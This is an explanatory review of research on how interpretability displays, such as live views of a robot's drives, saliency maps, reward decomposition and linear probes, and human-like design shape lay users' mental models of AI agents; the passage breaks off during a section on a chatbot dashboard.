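# How interpretability tools and human-like design affect people's understanding of AI agents

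## What it means to understand an AI agent, and how researchers measure it

An AI agent is a robot or program that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Examples include wheeled robots that steer around obstacles as they roam a room, programs that play strategy games, chatbots that search for information during a conversation, and software that edits files or fills in web forms for its owner. Both developers and lay users have to make sense of agents. Developers need to find out why an agent has gone wrong. Lay users own agents, work with them or just encounter them, and have no training in how such systems work.

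Both groups mostly see an agent's behaviour, while its causes lie in code, sensor readings or billions of learned numbers. Designers can influence how people interpret that behaviour in two ways. They can display some of the causes with an interpretability tool, which is any method that turns an agent's internal workings or records into something a person can read, such as a live diagram of a robot's goals or the text a language model writes before it answers. They can also give the agent a face, a voice, a name or a chatty manner. Either choice can make people's beliefs about the agent more accurate or less accurate. Either can also make people like or trust the agent more without correcting their false beliefs, so how researchers test understanding matters a great deal.

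### Mental models

Researchers use the term "mental model" for a person's working beliefs about what a system does, why, and what it will do next. The idea comes from cognitive psychology. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), a paper on language models that help their users understand them, cites Philip Johnson-Laird's 1983 definition of a mental model as an internal representation that people build of an external reality to understand the world and reason about it. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a review of ways to test explanations, includes the user's task, goals and current situation in the mental model, as well as the system itself, and warns that mental models are rarely complete or coherent.

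Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, distinguish a functional mental model, which is knowledge of what a system does and how to use it, from a structural one, which is knowledge of its inner workings. They cite research on adaptive cruise control in which drivers who understood the operating logic were better at overriding unsafe behaviour than drivers who knew only the controls. People may also reason about a system by analogy with something familiar, or treat it as a kind of person. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a systematic review of 88 studies, found both framings in the research, alongside functional and structural models.

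### Human-likeness in the observer and in the product

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2016) argue in *What Does the Robot Think?* that the human ability to understand others developed among people and animals, and relies on assumptions that a machine may not meet. That origin is a plausible reason why people compare machines to humans.

Anthropomorphism is an observer's attribution of human traits, such as thoughts or feelings, to something that is not human. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) defines anthropomorphic design as the deliberate addition of human-like cues, including names, faces, emotional language and first-person speech. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (Axelsson and Shevlin, 2026) uses the term anthropomimesis for the designer's part, and points out that either can occur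 without the other. For example, viewers of a classic animation by the psychologists Heider and Simmel saw pursuit, conflict and fear in the movements of plain triangles and circles. Conversely, designers can overdo the human features of an obviously non-human machine until it strikes people as fake.

Researchers have often confused a robot's human-like features with anthropomorphism, which is people's perception of the robot as human-like. Axelsson and Shevlin cite an earlier review that found seven definitions of anthropomorphism across 57 robot studies, though most commonly the studies gave no definition. They also criticise ABOT, a widely used database that records robots' physical features, such as eyelashes and a nose, and uses them to predict how human-like people will find each robot. Using the feature count to measure anthropomorphism assumes that these features cause it, which experiments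 should test. *Anthropomorphism in human–robot interactions* (2023) likewise treats anthropomorphism as a cognition and separates it from its causes and consequences.

Freire and colleagues distinguish attributing agency (planning, self-control, communication) from attributing experience (pain, pleasure, hunger). Someone can credit a robot with plans without crediting it with feelings. Freire and colleagues' definition also leaves open whether a given attribution is mistaken.

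### The fourth EPSRC principle

British public research funders were already worried about mistaken attributions in 2010. That September, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and its arts and humanities counterpart held a retreat where people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences drafted five rules for robotics. The rules went online in 2011, and *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) reprints them with commentary. They apply to the people who design, sell and use robots, whereas Isaac Asimov's fictional laws apply to the robots themselves.

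The fourth rule has two versions. The semi-legal version states that robots are manufactured artefacts, that designers should not make them deceptive to exploit vulnerable users, and that "their machine nature should be transparent". The version for general readers forbids using "the illusion of emotions and intent" to exploit vulnerable users, but does not mention transparency.

The drafters were thinking of a robot toy that may be good company for someone who cannot keep a pet. Once the owner has grown attached to it, the manufacturer could claim that the robot has needs or desires, and charge for them. The drafters were willing to allow lifelike robots that give an impression of intelligence, provided that anyone who owns or meets one can "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what it really is. They found this the hardest of the five rules to phrase and left open how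 to carry it out, though suggestions included bar-codes and a public register. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls that the academics present were strikingly unanimous that the greatest moral hazard was the charisma of robots and people's eagerness to invest their own identity in machines. According to Bryson, this confusion would let companies and governments pass off robots as responsible for human lives.

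Collins (2017), in *Vulnerable users*, questions whether the rule is correct as a statement about the nature of robots. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, consider it too easy to satisfy, because a technical manual on a website would be enough, even though users would have to find, read and understand it. They want end users to be able to request an accurate account of the robot's capabilities, goals, progress, sensory inputs and reliability, along with reports of unexpected events.

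Understanding an AI agent requires far more than recognising that it is a machine. A person may know that a robot is a machine and have no idea why it has just turned left. That knowledge may not even protect people as the drafters hoped, because, as Freire and colleagues warn, people who know they are talking to a program may still respond to it as if it had a mind. Researchers therefore cannot assess people's mental model of a machine by testing only whether they recognise it as one.

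### What each measure can show

The most open-ended method is to have people write down what the agent is doing and why, and to score their answers against the facts. Wortham and colleagues gave each answer about a small robot 0, 1 or 2 points and added up the points for three answers. Scorers can also count how much of an expert's account appears in a user's. *Measures for explainable AI* breaks an expert's account of a car's cruise control into ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions. The share of these that a user mentions roughly measures completeness, but it does not reflect any false beliefs the user has added. Free text can reveal misconceptions that researchers did not think to ask about. However, it is slow to score, people cannot always put what they know into words, and the scorer needs to know the true answer. If a robot follows a fixed plan, the scorer can take that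 answer from the plan, but there may be no agreed account of why a large neural network acted as it did.

Asking people to predict what an agent will do avoids some of these problems. In one series of studies that the same review describes, participants watched a replay of a strategy game between two software agents. The researchers paused it every few decisions and had participants predict the next action, then describe what the agent actually did, and then explain their reasoning. Predictions are quick to collect and either right or wrong. However, people can be right by luck, and the results depend on which cases are chosen. If a robot nearly always drives straight on, anyone can seem good at predicting it. The review therefore recommends collecting a confidence rating and a justification with each prediction. It also cites cases where people had one kind of competence without another.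 People whose diagrams of a system were adequate did not predict it better, and people ran a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or plainly wrong understanding of it.

In error-finding tasks, researchers plant mistakes in either an explanation or the system's output and see who notices. Rismani and colleagues tested a writing assistant, a simpler system than an agent. They had 48 people use it to write a job application letter, and planted a grammar or spelling mistake in two of every five suggestions. Beforehand, half the participants watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a longer one that also explained how it worked. People who saw the longer video did better on quiz questions about how the assistant worked, but then wrote letters with more errors for their length. In an exploratory analysis, they had also accepted more faulty suggestions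 per word.

The researchers suspect overtrust, but their evidence is thin. A pilot with eight people had suggested the opposite, and only 42% of the longer-video group were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group, although a check found no significant effect of native language. The error-finding task may also be a poor measure, since it tests a structural mental model only when the errors relate to the structure. Knowing that a language model generates suggestions and a filter trims them, for example, does not help anyone spot a misspelling.

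The easiest method is to ask people whether they understand. *Measures for explainable AI* offers a satisfaction scale for this, with items such as whether the explanation tells the user how the tool works. The answers measure people's sense of understanding, which can differ from their actual understanding. People often overestimate their grasp of complex systems until they are asked to explain them. In Wortham and colleagues' robot study, a display that sharply raised accuracy scores barely changed the share of viewers who said they understood the robot's objective.

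Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) set out to show in *Beyond Satisfaction* that people can be satisfied with explanations that don't help them. They had 189 people choose the ages at which hypothetical Americans should start drawing Social Security, the state pension. Everyone saw the right answer after each of ten practice cases. One group saw only the answer, a second also got a useful explanation (for example, that a person with a long lifespan should file later for larger monthly payments), and a third also got an empty explanation that merely restated that this age paid best. On ten further cases without help, people who had read useful explanations missed the best age by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 years after empty explanations and 2.9 after none. Only the difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant. The two groups that got explanations were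 equally satisfied with the agent.

Self-ratings had some value in this experiment, since people who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32). But the ratings were more closely related to how well people had done than to which explanations they had read. The test was also limited because it measured people's understanding of pension decisions, which someone could master without learning anything about how the program computed its answers.

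Trust scales measure a person's mental model even less directly. The eight-item scale in *Measures for explainable AI* covers confidence, wariness, speed and whether the user likes the system. One item is "I can count on it to be correct all the time." A person who strongly agrees with this about an agent that makes mistakes gets a higher trust score because they misunderstand the agent. For the same reason, *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that explanations should raise trust only where it is justified. A single score also hides the fact that people normally trust a system for some tasks and distrust it for others.

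Reliance is how people act on a system's output, regardless of how they say they feel about it. It is appropriate when they accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. Theodorou and colleagues similarly describe calibrated trust as having a mental model of the system, relying on it within its capabilities and knowing its limits. Researchers can measure reliance from click logs, but the result depends heavily on which metric they calculate.

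### Ten runs, two viewers

Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times and succeeds in seven. Two viewers watch recordings of the runs and approve or reject each one. Viewer A approves all ten. Viewer B approves six of the seven correct runs and one of the three wrong ones.

| | Viewer A | Viewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs approved | 10 of 10 (100%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Correct runs approved | 7 of 7 (100%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |
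| Wrong runs approved | 3 of 3 (100%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Right verdicts | 7 of 10 (70%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

Viewer A agrees with the agent much more often than Viewer B, and would probably score higher on a trust scale too. But Viewer A's verdicts carry no information about which runs are correct, because Viewer A accepts correct and wrong runs at the same rate. Viewer A's 70% accuracy is the agent's own success rate, which someone could match without watching the runs. Viewer B correctly approves six runs and correctly rejects two. Viewer B accepts 86% of the correct runs but 33% of the wrong ones, which shows an ability to tell them apart.

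Accuracy alone would also have been misleading. If the agent improved until it was right in 90% of runs, Viewer A would be 90% accurate by approving everything, while Viewer B, with unchanged acceptance rates, would average about 84%. Viewer A scores higher once the agent succeeds in more than roughly 82% of runs. Because blind approval can look like skill when the agent is good, researchers need to report separately how often viewers accept wrong runs, a form of false trust.

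Even Viewer B has not shown that they understand the agent, because someone who knows the task well can check the results and reject the bad ones without knowing how the agent produced them. *Measures for explainable AI* therefore recommends that any study use more than one method to draw out people's mental models. But the review of 88 studies found that the type of system and the habits of each research community shape the choice of method more than theory does. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal, add that each method rests on its own assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes results hard to compare.

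A false belief about an AI agent can do more harm when the agent acts on the user's behalf, because the damage can happen before the user has any output to approve. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a user who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files named in a project's .gitignore list. That list only keeps files out of the project's version history, so the agent may still read them and send passwords or other sensitive data to an outside company. The user could approve every correct code change and reject every faulty one while still holding this belief. To detect it, a researcher would have to ask the user what the agent can read, or have the user predict what the agent will do in a run that involves such a file.

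## Live displays of a robot's goals and priorities

Agents are easiest to inspect when their designers have written out all their goals by hand. One such agent is R5, a small tracked robot that Robert Wortham built at the University of Bath. It has bare wires and circuit boards, a multicoloured headlight, and a movable head that carries an ultrasonic range finder and a heat sensor. It roams a space looking for people, as a robot might after a building collapse or in a commercial cold store. Wortham and his colleagues used R5 to test whether lay users understand a robot better when a screen shows which of its goals is active at each moment.

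### R5's reactive plan

R5 chooses its actions from a reactive plan, a fixed hierarchy of prioritised goals and the conditions that trigger them. A program called Instinct runs the plan. Wortham, Gaudl and Bryson (2019), in *Instinct*, contrast this approach with that of Shakey, an early robot that built a model of its surroundings and worked out a plan before acting. Such robots struggled when the world changed faster than they could plan. Instinct instead checks the sensors against its plan several times a second and runs the highest-priority goal whose conditions hold. The design draws on studies of how animals such as sticklebacks and gulls choose between actions.

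Each top-level goal in the plan is a drive. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, list R5's six drives from the highest priority to the lowest:

| Drive | What triggers it | What R5 then does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | An obstacle is close, and R5 is not busy confirming that a human is there | Shuts down for a fixed time to save its battery |
| Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current, for example because R5 is jammed | Stops, signals for help and waits |
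| Moving So Look | R5 is moving but its head is not scanning | Scans ahead for obstacles |
| Detect Human | R5 has travelled some distance since it last confirmed a human, an obstacle is close ahead, and the heat sensor picks up warmth that could come from a person | Moves and shows coloured lights to get the person to move around in front of it |
| Emergency Avoid | Infrared sensors at the corners pick up a nearby obstacle | Reverses a little and turns towards the clearer side |
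| Roam | R5 is not sleeping | Drives around, slowing down and turning when obstacles are ahead |

Sleep is first because it can come to outrank the other drives, but its priority starts very low and rises steadily until R5 has slept. Similarly, a hungry animal will take risks for food that a well-fed one would not. R5 also sleeps only near an obstacle, so that it does not shut down on open floor where someone could trip over it.

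Only one drive can be active in any cycle. Moving and turning take much longer than a cycle, so an unfinished action returns the status "in progress" and the planner keeps checking the other drives while the wheels turn. If R5 gets jammed while roaming, the motor current rises, the Protect Motors drive takes over from Roam, and the robot stops. The planner also stores how far it got with each drive, so it can resume an interrupted drive where it left off if the conditions for that drive still hold.

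### From a sensor reading to a highlighted drive

Suppose R5 is roaming around its pen and comes too close to a rubber duck. One of its corner sensors picks up infrared light reflected from the duck. In the experiments the planner usually ran eight cycles a second, so it would check this reading almost at once. The condition for the Sleep drive may now be met, because an obstacle is close, but R5 slept recently and the drive's priority is still too low. The next three drives are ruled out because the motors are drawing a normal current, the head is already scanning, and the duck gives off no heat. Emergency Avoid is triggered and outranks Roam, so R5 backs away from the duck and turns.

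While this happens, Instinct sends out status messages over WiFi. Six types of message record that a part of the plan has started, succeeded, failed, hit an error or is still in progress, or that the planner has checked a sensor. The messages identify each part of the plan by a number because R5's processor has only eight kilobytes of working memory, which leaves no room for names. A program on a laptop looks up the number, replaces it with the name "Emergency Avoid", and saves the message. ABOD3, a program that draws the plan as a tree of labelled boxes, then highlights the box with that name. Once R5 has turned away, the highlight fades and Roam lights up again.

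ABOD3's highlighting is highly faithful, meaning that it closely matches the process that produced the behaviour. The messages come from the planner as it selects each action, so nobody has to guess the reasons afterwards. But R5's designers chose the words in the boxes, and they don't affect the planner. It would run the same way if "Detect Human" were called "Drive 4". That drive responds to warmth near an obstacle, which could come from an animal, and Wortham and colleagues concede that it is not a particularly accurate way to detect people.

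### How much of the plan ABOD3 shows

A planner like this may call parts of its plan thousands of times a minute, too fast for anyone to follow each call. In the display described in *ABOD3* (Theodorou, 2017), a box flashes when the planner calls it, glows more brightly the more often the planner has called it recently, and then dims over a period that the user can set. A viewer who looks a moment late can still see what just happened. The glow also helps developers spot two parts of a plan that keep triggering and interrupting each other.

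ABOD3 can hide any branch of the tree, so lay users can see just the drives, while developers can also see the steps beneath them, sensor information and progress towards each goal. Theodorou and colleagues justify this with an earlier field study in which people without a technical background neither understood nor remembered information from sensors, though they could grasp basic ideas about machine learning. They expect the right amount of detail to depend on the robot's purpose too, and think a military robot's operator needs far more than someone talking to a robot receptionist.

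The detailed records helped developers of R5 debug the robot. It sometimes hit obstacles that it should have avoided, and the developers could not easily reproduce the fault. They watched the robot alongside the log of its plan and quickly traced the problem to an interaction between two drives.

Hiding detail limits what a lay user can learn from the display. Someone who sees only the drives can tell that R5 turned because Emergency Avoid became active, but not which sensor triggered it or why R5 went left instead of right.

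### Two experiments with the display

Wortham and colleagues tested ABOD3 online and in person. The online experiment, first reported in 2016, had 45 participants in two groups with similar numbers of programmers and a similar balance of men and women. Both groups watched the same five-minute recording of R5 moving around a pen and interacting with a researcher. One group's video also showed the robot's six drives, which lit up in time with its movements. The researchers did not explain to the viewers what the display meant.

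For the second experiment, the team exhibited R5 at a science centre in Bristol for three days. Fifty-five adult visitors watched it for at least three minutes. A large monitor at the front of the pen showed ABOD3 only during some periods.

Participants described in their own words what the robot's task was, why its lights flashed and what the person was doing. Each answer could earn up to 2 points, for a maximum score of 6.

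| | Online, robot only | Online, with display | In person, robot only | In person, with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| Accuracy (0–6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rating of its intelligence (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |
| Said they understood its objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |

Viewers with the display scored over 80% higher in both experiments, and chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.0065 online and p = 0.0013 in person). But the samples were too small to estimate the benefit precisely. The published averages and spreads give 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.5 to 2.6 points for the online gain and 0.7 to 2.6 points for the in-person gain, so the true benefit could be modest or very large.

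The display did not significantly change how intelligent people thought the robot was. Wortham and colleagues had expected it to make people less inclined to describe R5 in human terms, but online viewers who saw the display were more likely to say that R5 was thinking than those who did not. They suggest that viewers were surprised by how many steps the robot went through, because most people assume that moving around a room is easy. But the finding may be a fluke. It only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.050), so one viewer answering differently would have been enough to make it non-significant, and the difference among people who saw the robot in person was small and far from significant. It is also unclear what viewers meant when they said that R5 was thinking. Some may have meant that it was selecting actions, which is true, and others that it had conscious thoughts.

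The display affected people's confidence in their understanding differently from their accuracy. Online, it barely changed the share who said they understood what R5 was trying to do, but in person that share rose from half to nearly nine in ten. Wortham and colleagues speculate that the robot's physical presence makes its objective more confusing without a display and more obvious with one, but say that this needs further testing. Many people were overconfident. In the online group without the display, two-thirds said they understood the objective, yet the group earned less than a third of the available points.

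The display may also have made the robot more enjoyable to watch. At the science centre, 12 of the 27 visitors who saw the display said they felt happy and 10 said they felt excited. Of the 28 who did not see it, 5 said they felt happy and 5 said they felt excited. The overall difference in reported emotion was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062).

### The wrong stories viewers still told

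Some people who had watched the drives light up still badly misunderstood R5. In their 2016 report on the online experiment, Wortham and colleagues quote several of these viewers, all with degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. One thought R5 might be making a 3D map, and had wondered whether it would then throw something into a bucket. Another thought it was aiming for a black spot in a picture. A third asked whether it was trying to find an abstract picture and work out how to complete it. A fourth thought it was collecting information about the layout or dimensions of the room.

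R5 had no such goals. The researchers think that viewers filled gaps in their understanding with objects they could see in the pen and with what they already knew about robots. The display gave viewers little reason to reject these stories, because it showed R5's drives but didn't indicate that these were its only goals or that it made no map. Someone who believed that R5 was mapping the room could see Roam and Moving So Look light up and assume they were parts of the mapping. A short list of things R5 could not do might have corrected this belief more directly than highlighting could.

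*Using Other Minds*, Wortham's 2018 doctoral thesis, reports that mental model accuracy never rose above 59% in any of the experiments with R5, some of which used larger online samples or versions of the robot that talked or wore a bee-like cover. That figure matches the in-person score of 3.52 out of 6. It is a group average, and individual scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 points among viewers who had the display and 1.4 among those who did not. The display therefore probably helped some people a great deal and others very little.

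The 59% figure also depends on the maximum score, which is unclear. The questionnaire had a fourth open question, about why the robot stopped every so often. The researchers left it out of the online scores because people understood it in different ways. For the science centre they reworded it and included it in the analysis, but they still give the scale as 0 to 6. If all four questions were worth 2 points each, the maximum would be 8, and 3.52 points would be only 44%. The comparison between the two groups would still hold, since both answered the same questions, but the level of understanding would be even lower.

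Ramaraj, Sahay and colleagues (2019) got a similar result with different tools. In *Transparency Mechanisms to Improve Robot Failure Identification*, 64 online participants tried to work out what had gone wrong in 12 scenarios with a simulated tabletop robot. They identified failures more accurately when they could ask the robot questions, with or without a visual display, than when they had no help. Their mental models improved but were still not accurate.

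### How well the experiments isolate the display

A single researcher marked all the answers about R5 without knowing who had written them or which group the writers were in. This guards against deliberate favouritism, but the blinding may have been imperfect, because an answer that named a drive would suggest that its writer had seen the display. A second marker would have shown how far the scores depended on one person's judgement of what counted as "partially accurate".

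Another weakness of the in-person experiment is that the team switched the display on and off for whole periods of the day instead of assigning each visitor at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways unrelated to ABOD3. Visitors who saw the display were eight years younger on average (40 against 48), and 9 of them had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with 5 in the other group. The researchers who interacted with R5 in the pen could presumably see whether the monitor was on, and might have unintentionally behaved differently. The online experiment avoids these problems because its groups were matched in advance and saw the same recording. It produced almost the same gain, so differences between visitors are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

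The labels on the drives are a more serious problem because they affected both experiments. R5's task was to search for humans, its lights flashed to encourage a person to move around in front of it, and the person in the pen was there for it to detect. Anyone who read "Detect Human" on the screen therefore had much of the answer to all three questions, even if they ignored when the box lit up. Visitors to the science centre could also keep watching the exhibit while they filled in the questionnaire, so they may have been able to copy words from the monitor.

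There is some evidence that people did not simply copy the labels, or always connect them with what the robot was doing. ABOD3 highlighted the Sleep drive whenever R5 stood still with its lights off, yet only one online viewer with the display said that the robot stopped to sleep. This was partly because the question was ambiguous, since R5 also pauses briefly to scan its surroundings. But when the researchers asked visitors to the science centre why it stopped "when all its lights go out", only six people answered correctly.

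Both experiments lacked two groups that could have separated the effect of the labels from that of the live highlighting. One would have received a printed list of the six drive names, and the other would have seen a live display with the boxes labelled A to F. If the printed list had raised scores as much as ABOD3 did, there would have been no measurable benefit from the highlighting on these questions. The experiments show that a live display with meaningful names helps people describe what R5 is doing. This is narrower than Wortham and colleagues' claim that the benefit comes from simply exposing the robot's control state in real time.

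Even if most of the improvement in understanding came from the labels, the benefit would be real, because a visitor who learns from a sign that a robot is looking for people has learned something true. However, a sign is much cheaper than a live display and conveys much less about how the robot chooses between its goals. The names may even mislead people about that. Someone who had read only the labels would probably guess that Emergency Avoid takes precedence over Detect Human, but Detect Human has the higher priority. A question about what R5 would do when both drives were triggered would have tested whether viewers had learned this, but the questionnaires included no prediction questions.

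### ABOD3-AR, a version for phones

ABOD3 needs a computer and a screen near the robot. *Improving Robot Transparency* (Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019), which shares its main title with the 2017 paper, presents ABOD3-AR, an Android app that shows the robot's plan on a phone. The user points the camera at R5 and drags a yellow rectangle around it. The app then tracks the robot and draws its drives beside it on the screen, numbered by priority. Because phone screens are small, the app first shows only the top levels of the plan. Tapping a drive reveals the steps beneath it and hides the other drives. Expert users can also display the raw messages from the server.

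To test the app, the researchers had 45 people watch R5 in a small pen for at least three minutes, 22 with the app and 23 without. Participants then rated the robot on five-point scales, most of them from the Godspeed questionnaire, a standard set of questions about how people perceive robots. They also answered yes-or-no questions about whether the robot was thinking, whether they would feel safe interacting with it and whether they would trust a robot like it in their home. Finally, they described in their own words what R5 was doing.

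People with the app rated R5 as more alive (3.27 against 2.39), more lively (4.14 against 3.30) and friendlier (3.77 against 3.17). The two groups rated its intelligence almost identically, and about half of each group said it was thinking.

The printed statistics contain errors. For "alive", the text gives t = −0.692 and p = 0.01, but in a study of this size that t value would mean a p value of about 0.49. The t value is almost certainly a misprint, because the averages and standard deviations in the results table give a t of about 2.7, which matches p = 0.01. The text also swaps the two groups' friendliness scores. The table supports all three differences, but they are weaker evidence because the study made at least eleven comparisons, and one difference among that many could easily arise by chance. A strict correction for the number of comparisons would leave only "lively" significant.

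None of these ratings measures accuracy. R5 is not alive, so a higher score on that scale could mean that the app made people's beliefs less accurate. Rotsidis and colleagues suggest a more favourable explanation, that the app let people see the robot selecting actions even when it seemed stuck or idle. If so, "lively" is a reasonable description of a planner that constantly checks its options. Displaying goals may have a similar effect on how people see humanoid robots. *Effects of Transparency in Humanoid Robots* (Mellmann, Arbuzova and colleagues, 2024) reports preliminary signs from a pilot study that people attributed more agency to the humanoid robot Pepper when they could see its goals.

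The app also seemed to increase trust. Among those who answered the question, 17 of 20 people with the app said they would trust a robot like R5 in their home, compared with 11 of 20 without it. Rotsidis and colleagues report this difference as significant (p = 0.038), but an exact test, which is better suited to such small numbers, gives p ≈ 0.08. The study did not test whether the extra trust was justified. Nearly everyone in both groups said they would feel safe putting a hand in front of the robot, which moves slowly and has no sharp edges.

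The only evidence about accuracy is the descriptions people wrote. Rotsidis and colleagues conclude from these that the app significantly improved understanding, but they did not score the answers or count how many were correct. They print seven randomly chosen answers from each group. Two of the people without the app thought R5 was taking pictures, and another thought it was looking for something specific. Several answers from people with the app were better, such as that R5 was exploring its surroundings and trying to detect humans. Their wording closely follows the names of the drives, so the label problem applies here too.

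Several people without the app called the robot "he", while nobody with the app did. The researchers take this as a sign that the app reduced anthropomorphism, even though its users rated R5 as more alive. They also suggest that people with the app trusted the robot more because they could see it had no equipment for recording sound or images. But in one of the seven printed answers from that group, a participant described R5 as "occasionally taking pictures".

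## Showing what a trained agent values and represents

ABOD3 could display R5's plan because a person had written the plan and named every drive in it. Nobody writes a plan for a neural network, a program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Training starts with millions or billions of random connection strengths, called weights, and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the network's output. Each time the network runs, it combines the input with the weights to compute intermediate numbers, called activations. Neither the weights nor the activations come with labels, such as "Detect Human", that a display could highlight.

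Inspecting a network's units, or neurons, one by one does not reveal a plan either. One neuron in an early image-recognition network responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Many researchers took this as evidence of superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same ones. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that they misread the evidence and that people can now understand most neurons, even in very large models. If so, future displays could use a network's neurons directly. But a neuron that responds to cat faces does not show what goals an agent has or how it ranks them, and few lay users could make sense of a long list of such neurons.

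Researchers have therefore built substitutes that estimate what a network responds to, which outcomes it favours and what information its activations hold. Unlike ABOD3, most add a step of inference, so researchers have to test whether the results are faithful to the network.

### Game-playing agents

Much of the early work used agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that lead to more reward. Many of these agents estimate the total reward that will follow from each available action, called the action's value, and take the action with the highest value.

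A saliency map is a heat map laid over the game screen. One way to make one is to blur a small patch of the image, run the network again and measure how much the action values change. This is repeated across the screen, and the map colours the patches with the largest changes most brightly. If blurring a ghost in Pac-Man changes the values a lot, the ghost appears bright. The viewer learns that the ghost affects the decision but not how, because the map could look the same whether the agent is fleeing the ghost or chasing it.

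Reward decomposition shows why one action scores higher than another. Designers divide the reward into named types and train the agent to predict each type separately. The value Q of taking action *a* in situation *s* is then a sum of parts:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

Take an agent in a strategy game that can attack either of two enemy forts, and that calculates these values:

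| Type of reward | Attack left fort | Attack right fort |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to enemy units | +60 | +45 |
| Destroying a fort | +20 | +50 |
| Damage to the agent's own base | −10 | −35 |
| **Total value** | **70** | **60** |

The agent attacks the left fort, although it predicts 30 more points for destruction from attacking the right one. It chooses the left because it predicts 15 more points for damage to enemy units and 25 fewer points of damage to its own base. A spectator who couldn't see these separate predictions might assume that the left fort was easier to destroy.

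The agent chooses by comparing these sums, so a bar chart of their parts accurately shows the last step of its decision. The chart does not explain why the network predicts so much damage from attacking on the right, and the prediction may be wrong. As with R5's drives, the designers choose the labels, so a viewer may learn a lot just from reading the names of the reward types.

Saliency maps and reward bars each explain one decision, whereas an agent may make thousands in a game. A strategy summary is a short video of selected moments that should give a viewer an idea of how the agent generally behaves. One common rule picks the moments with the most at stake, which it measures as the gap between the best and worst available actions:

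Importance(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

If the two forts were the agent's only options, the gap would be 10 points and the moment would probably not make the summary. A moment when one wrong turn would lose Pac-Man a life might have a gap of 200. But the rule depends on the agent's own estimates. If the network fails to predict a danger, it will give the safe and dangerous actions similar values, and the summary will tend to leave out the moments that would have revealed the weakness.

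Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) tested two of these tools in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*. The 124 participants, who had no training in AI, watched an agent play a simple strategy game. One group had saliency maps, another had bars showing the parts of each action's value, a third had both and a fourth had neither. Only the group with both tools had significantly better mental models, as shown by their descriptions of the agent, than the group with neither. Using both tools also took disproportionately high mental effort, and in some situations the people who had both predicted the agent's next action worse than every other group.

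*Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) combined strategy summaries with saliency maps for agents that played a Pac-Man game. Participants saw either high-stakes moments or randomly chosen moments of ordinary play, with or without saliency maps. Those who saw the high-stakes moments understood the agents significantly better. Saliency maps made no significant difference in most cases, although some evidence suggested that they helped people work out what information an agent relied on.

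*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies a stricter test of such explanations to language models. An explanation of a decision usually implies that some change in circumstances would have changed the decision. The paper checks this by editing a model's prompt and measuring how often its behaviour changes. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit changes the rate of some behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the rate moved by at least 50 points and as false if it moved by no more than 15. In one true claim, renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed whether the model misstated the function's range. The false claims are plausible too, because they come from edits that had seemed promising enough to try. Common sense alone is therefore a poor guide to which claims are true, so the test can show whether an explanation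 adds anything.

### A dashboard of a chatbot's assumptions about its user

A chatbot does not calculate a value for every possible reply, so there is no total to split into bars. Researchers can still look for particular information in its activations with a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates one fact from those numbers. To build one, they collect activations from many conversations for which they already know the answer, such as whether the user is an older adult. They then fit a weight to each activation number. For a new conversation, the probe multiplies each activation *x* by its weight *w*, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

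p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

If there were only three activations, with values of 2, −1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −1, the weighted sum would be 0.8 and the probability 69%.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chatbot model that anyone can download. Each probe took 5,120 of the model's activations as input. The researchers could not find enough real conversations with labelled users, so they had language models write 13,900 conversations in which one side played a given type of user. Another model, GPT-4, inferred the types from the conversations and agreed with the labels in 88% of cases for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but it could not reliably judge education.

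A probe may find information that the network never uses. To test for this, Chen and colleagues shifted the activations toward one type of user and then toward a contrasting type. They used 30 questions per attribute, including one about how to style one's hair for a formal event. A shift counted as successful if GPT-4 could match the two answers to the correct types of user. The researchers trained separate "control" probes to make these shifts because the probes that were best at reading attributes were not the best at changing the answers.

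| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading probes: accuracy on unseen synthetic conversations | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
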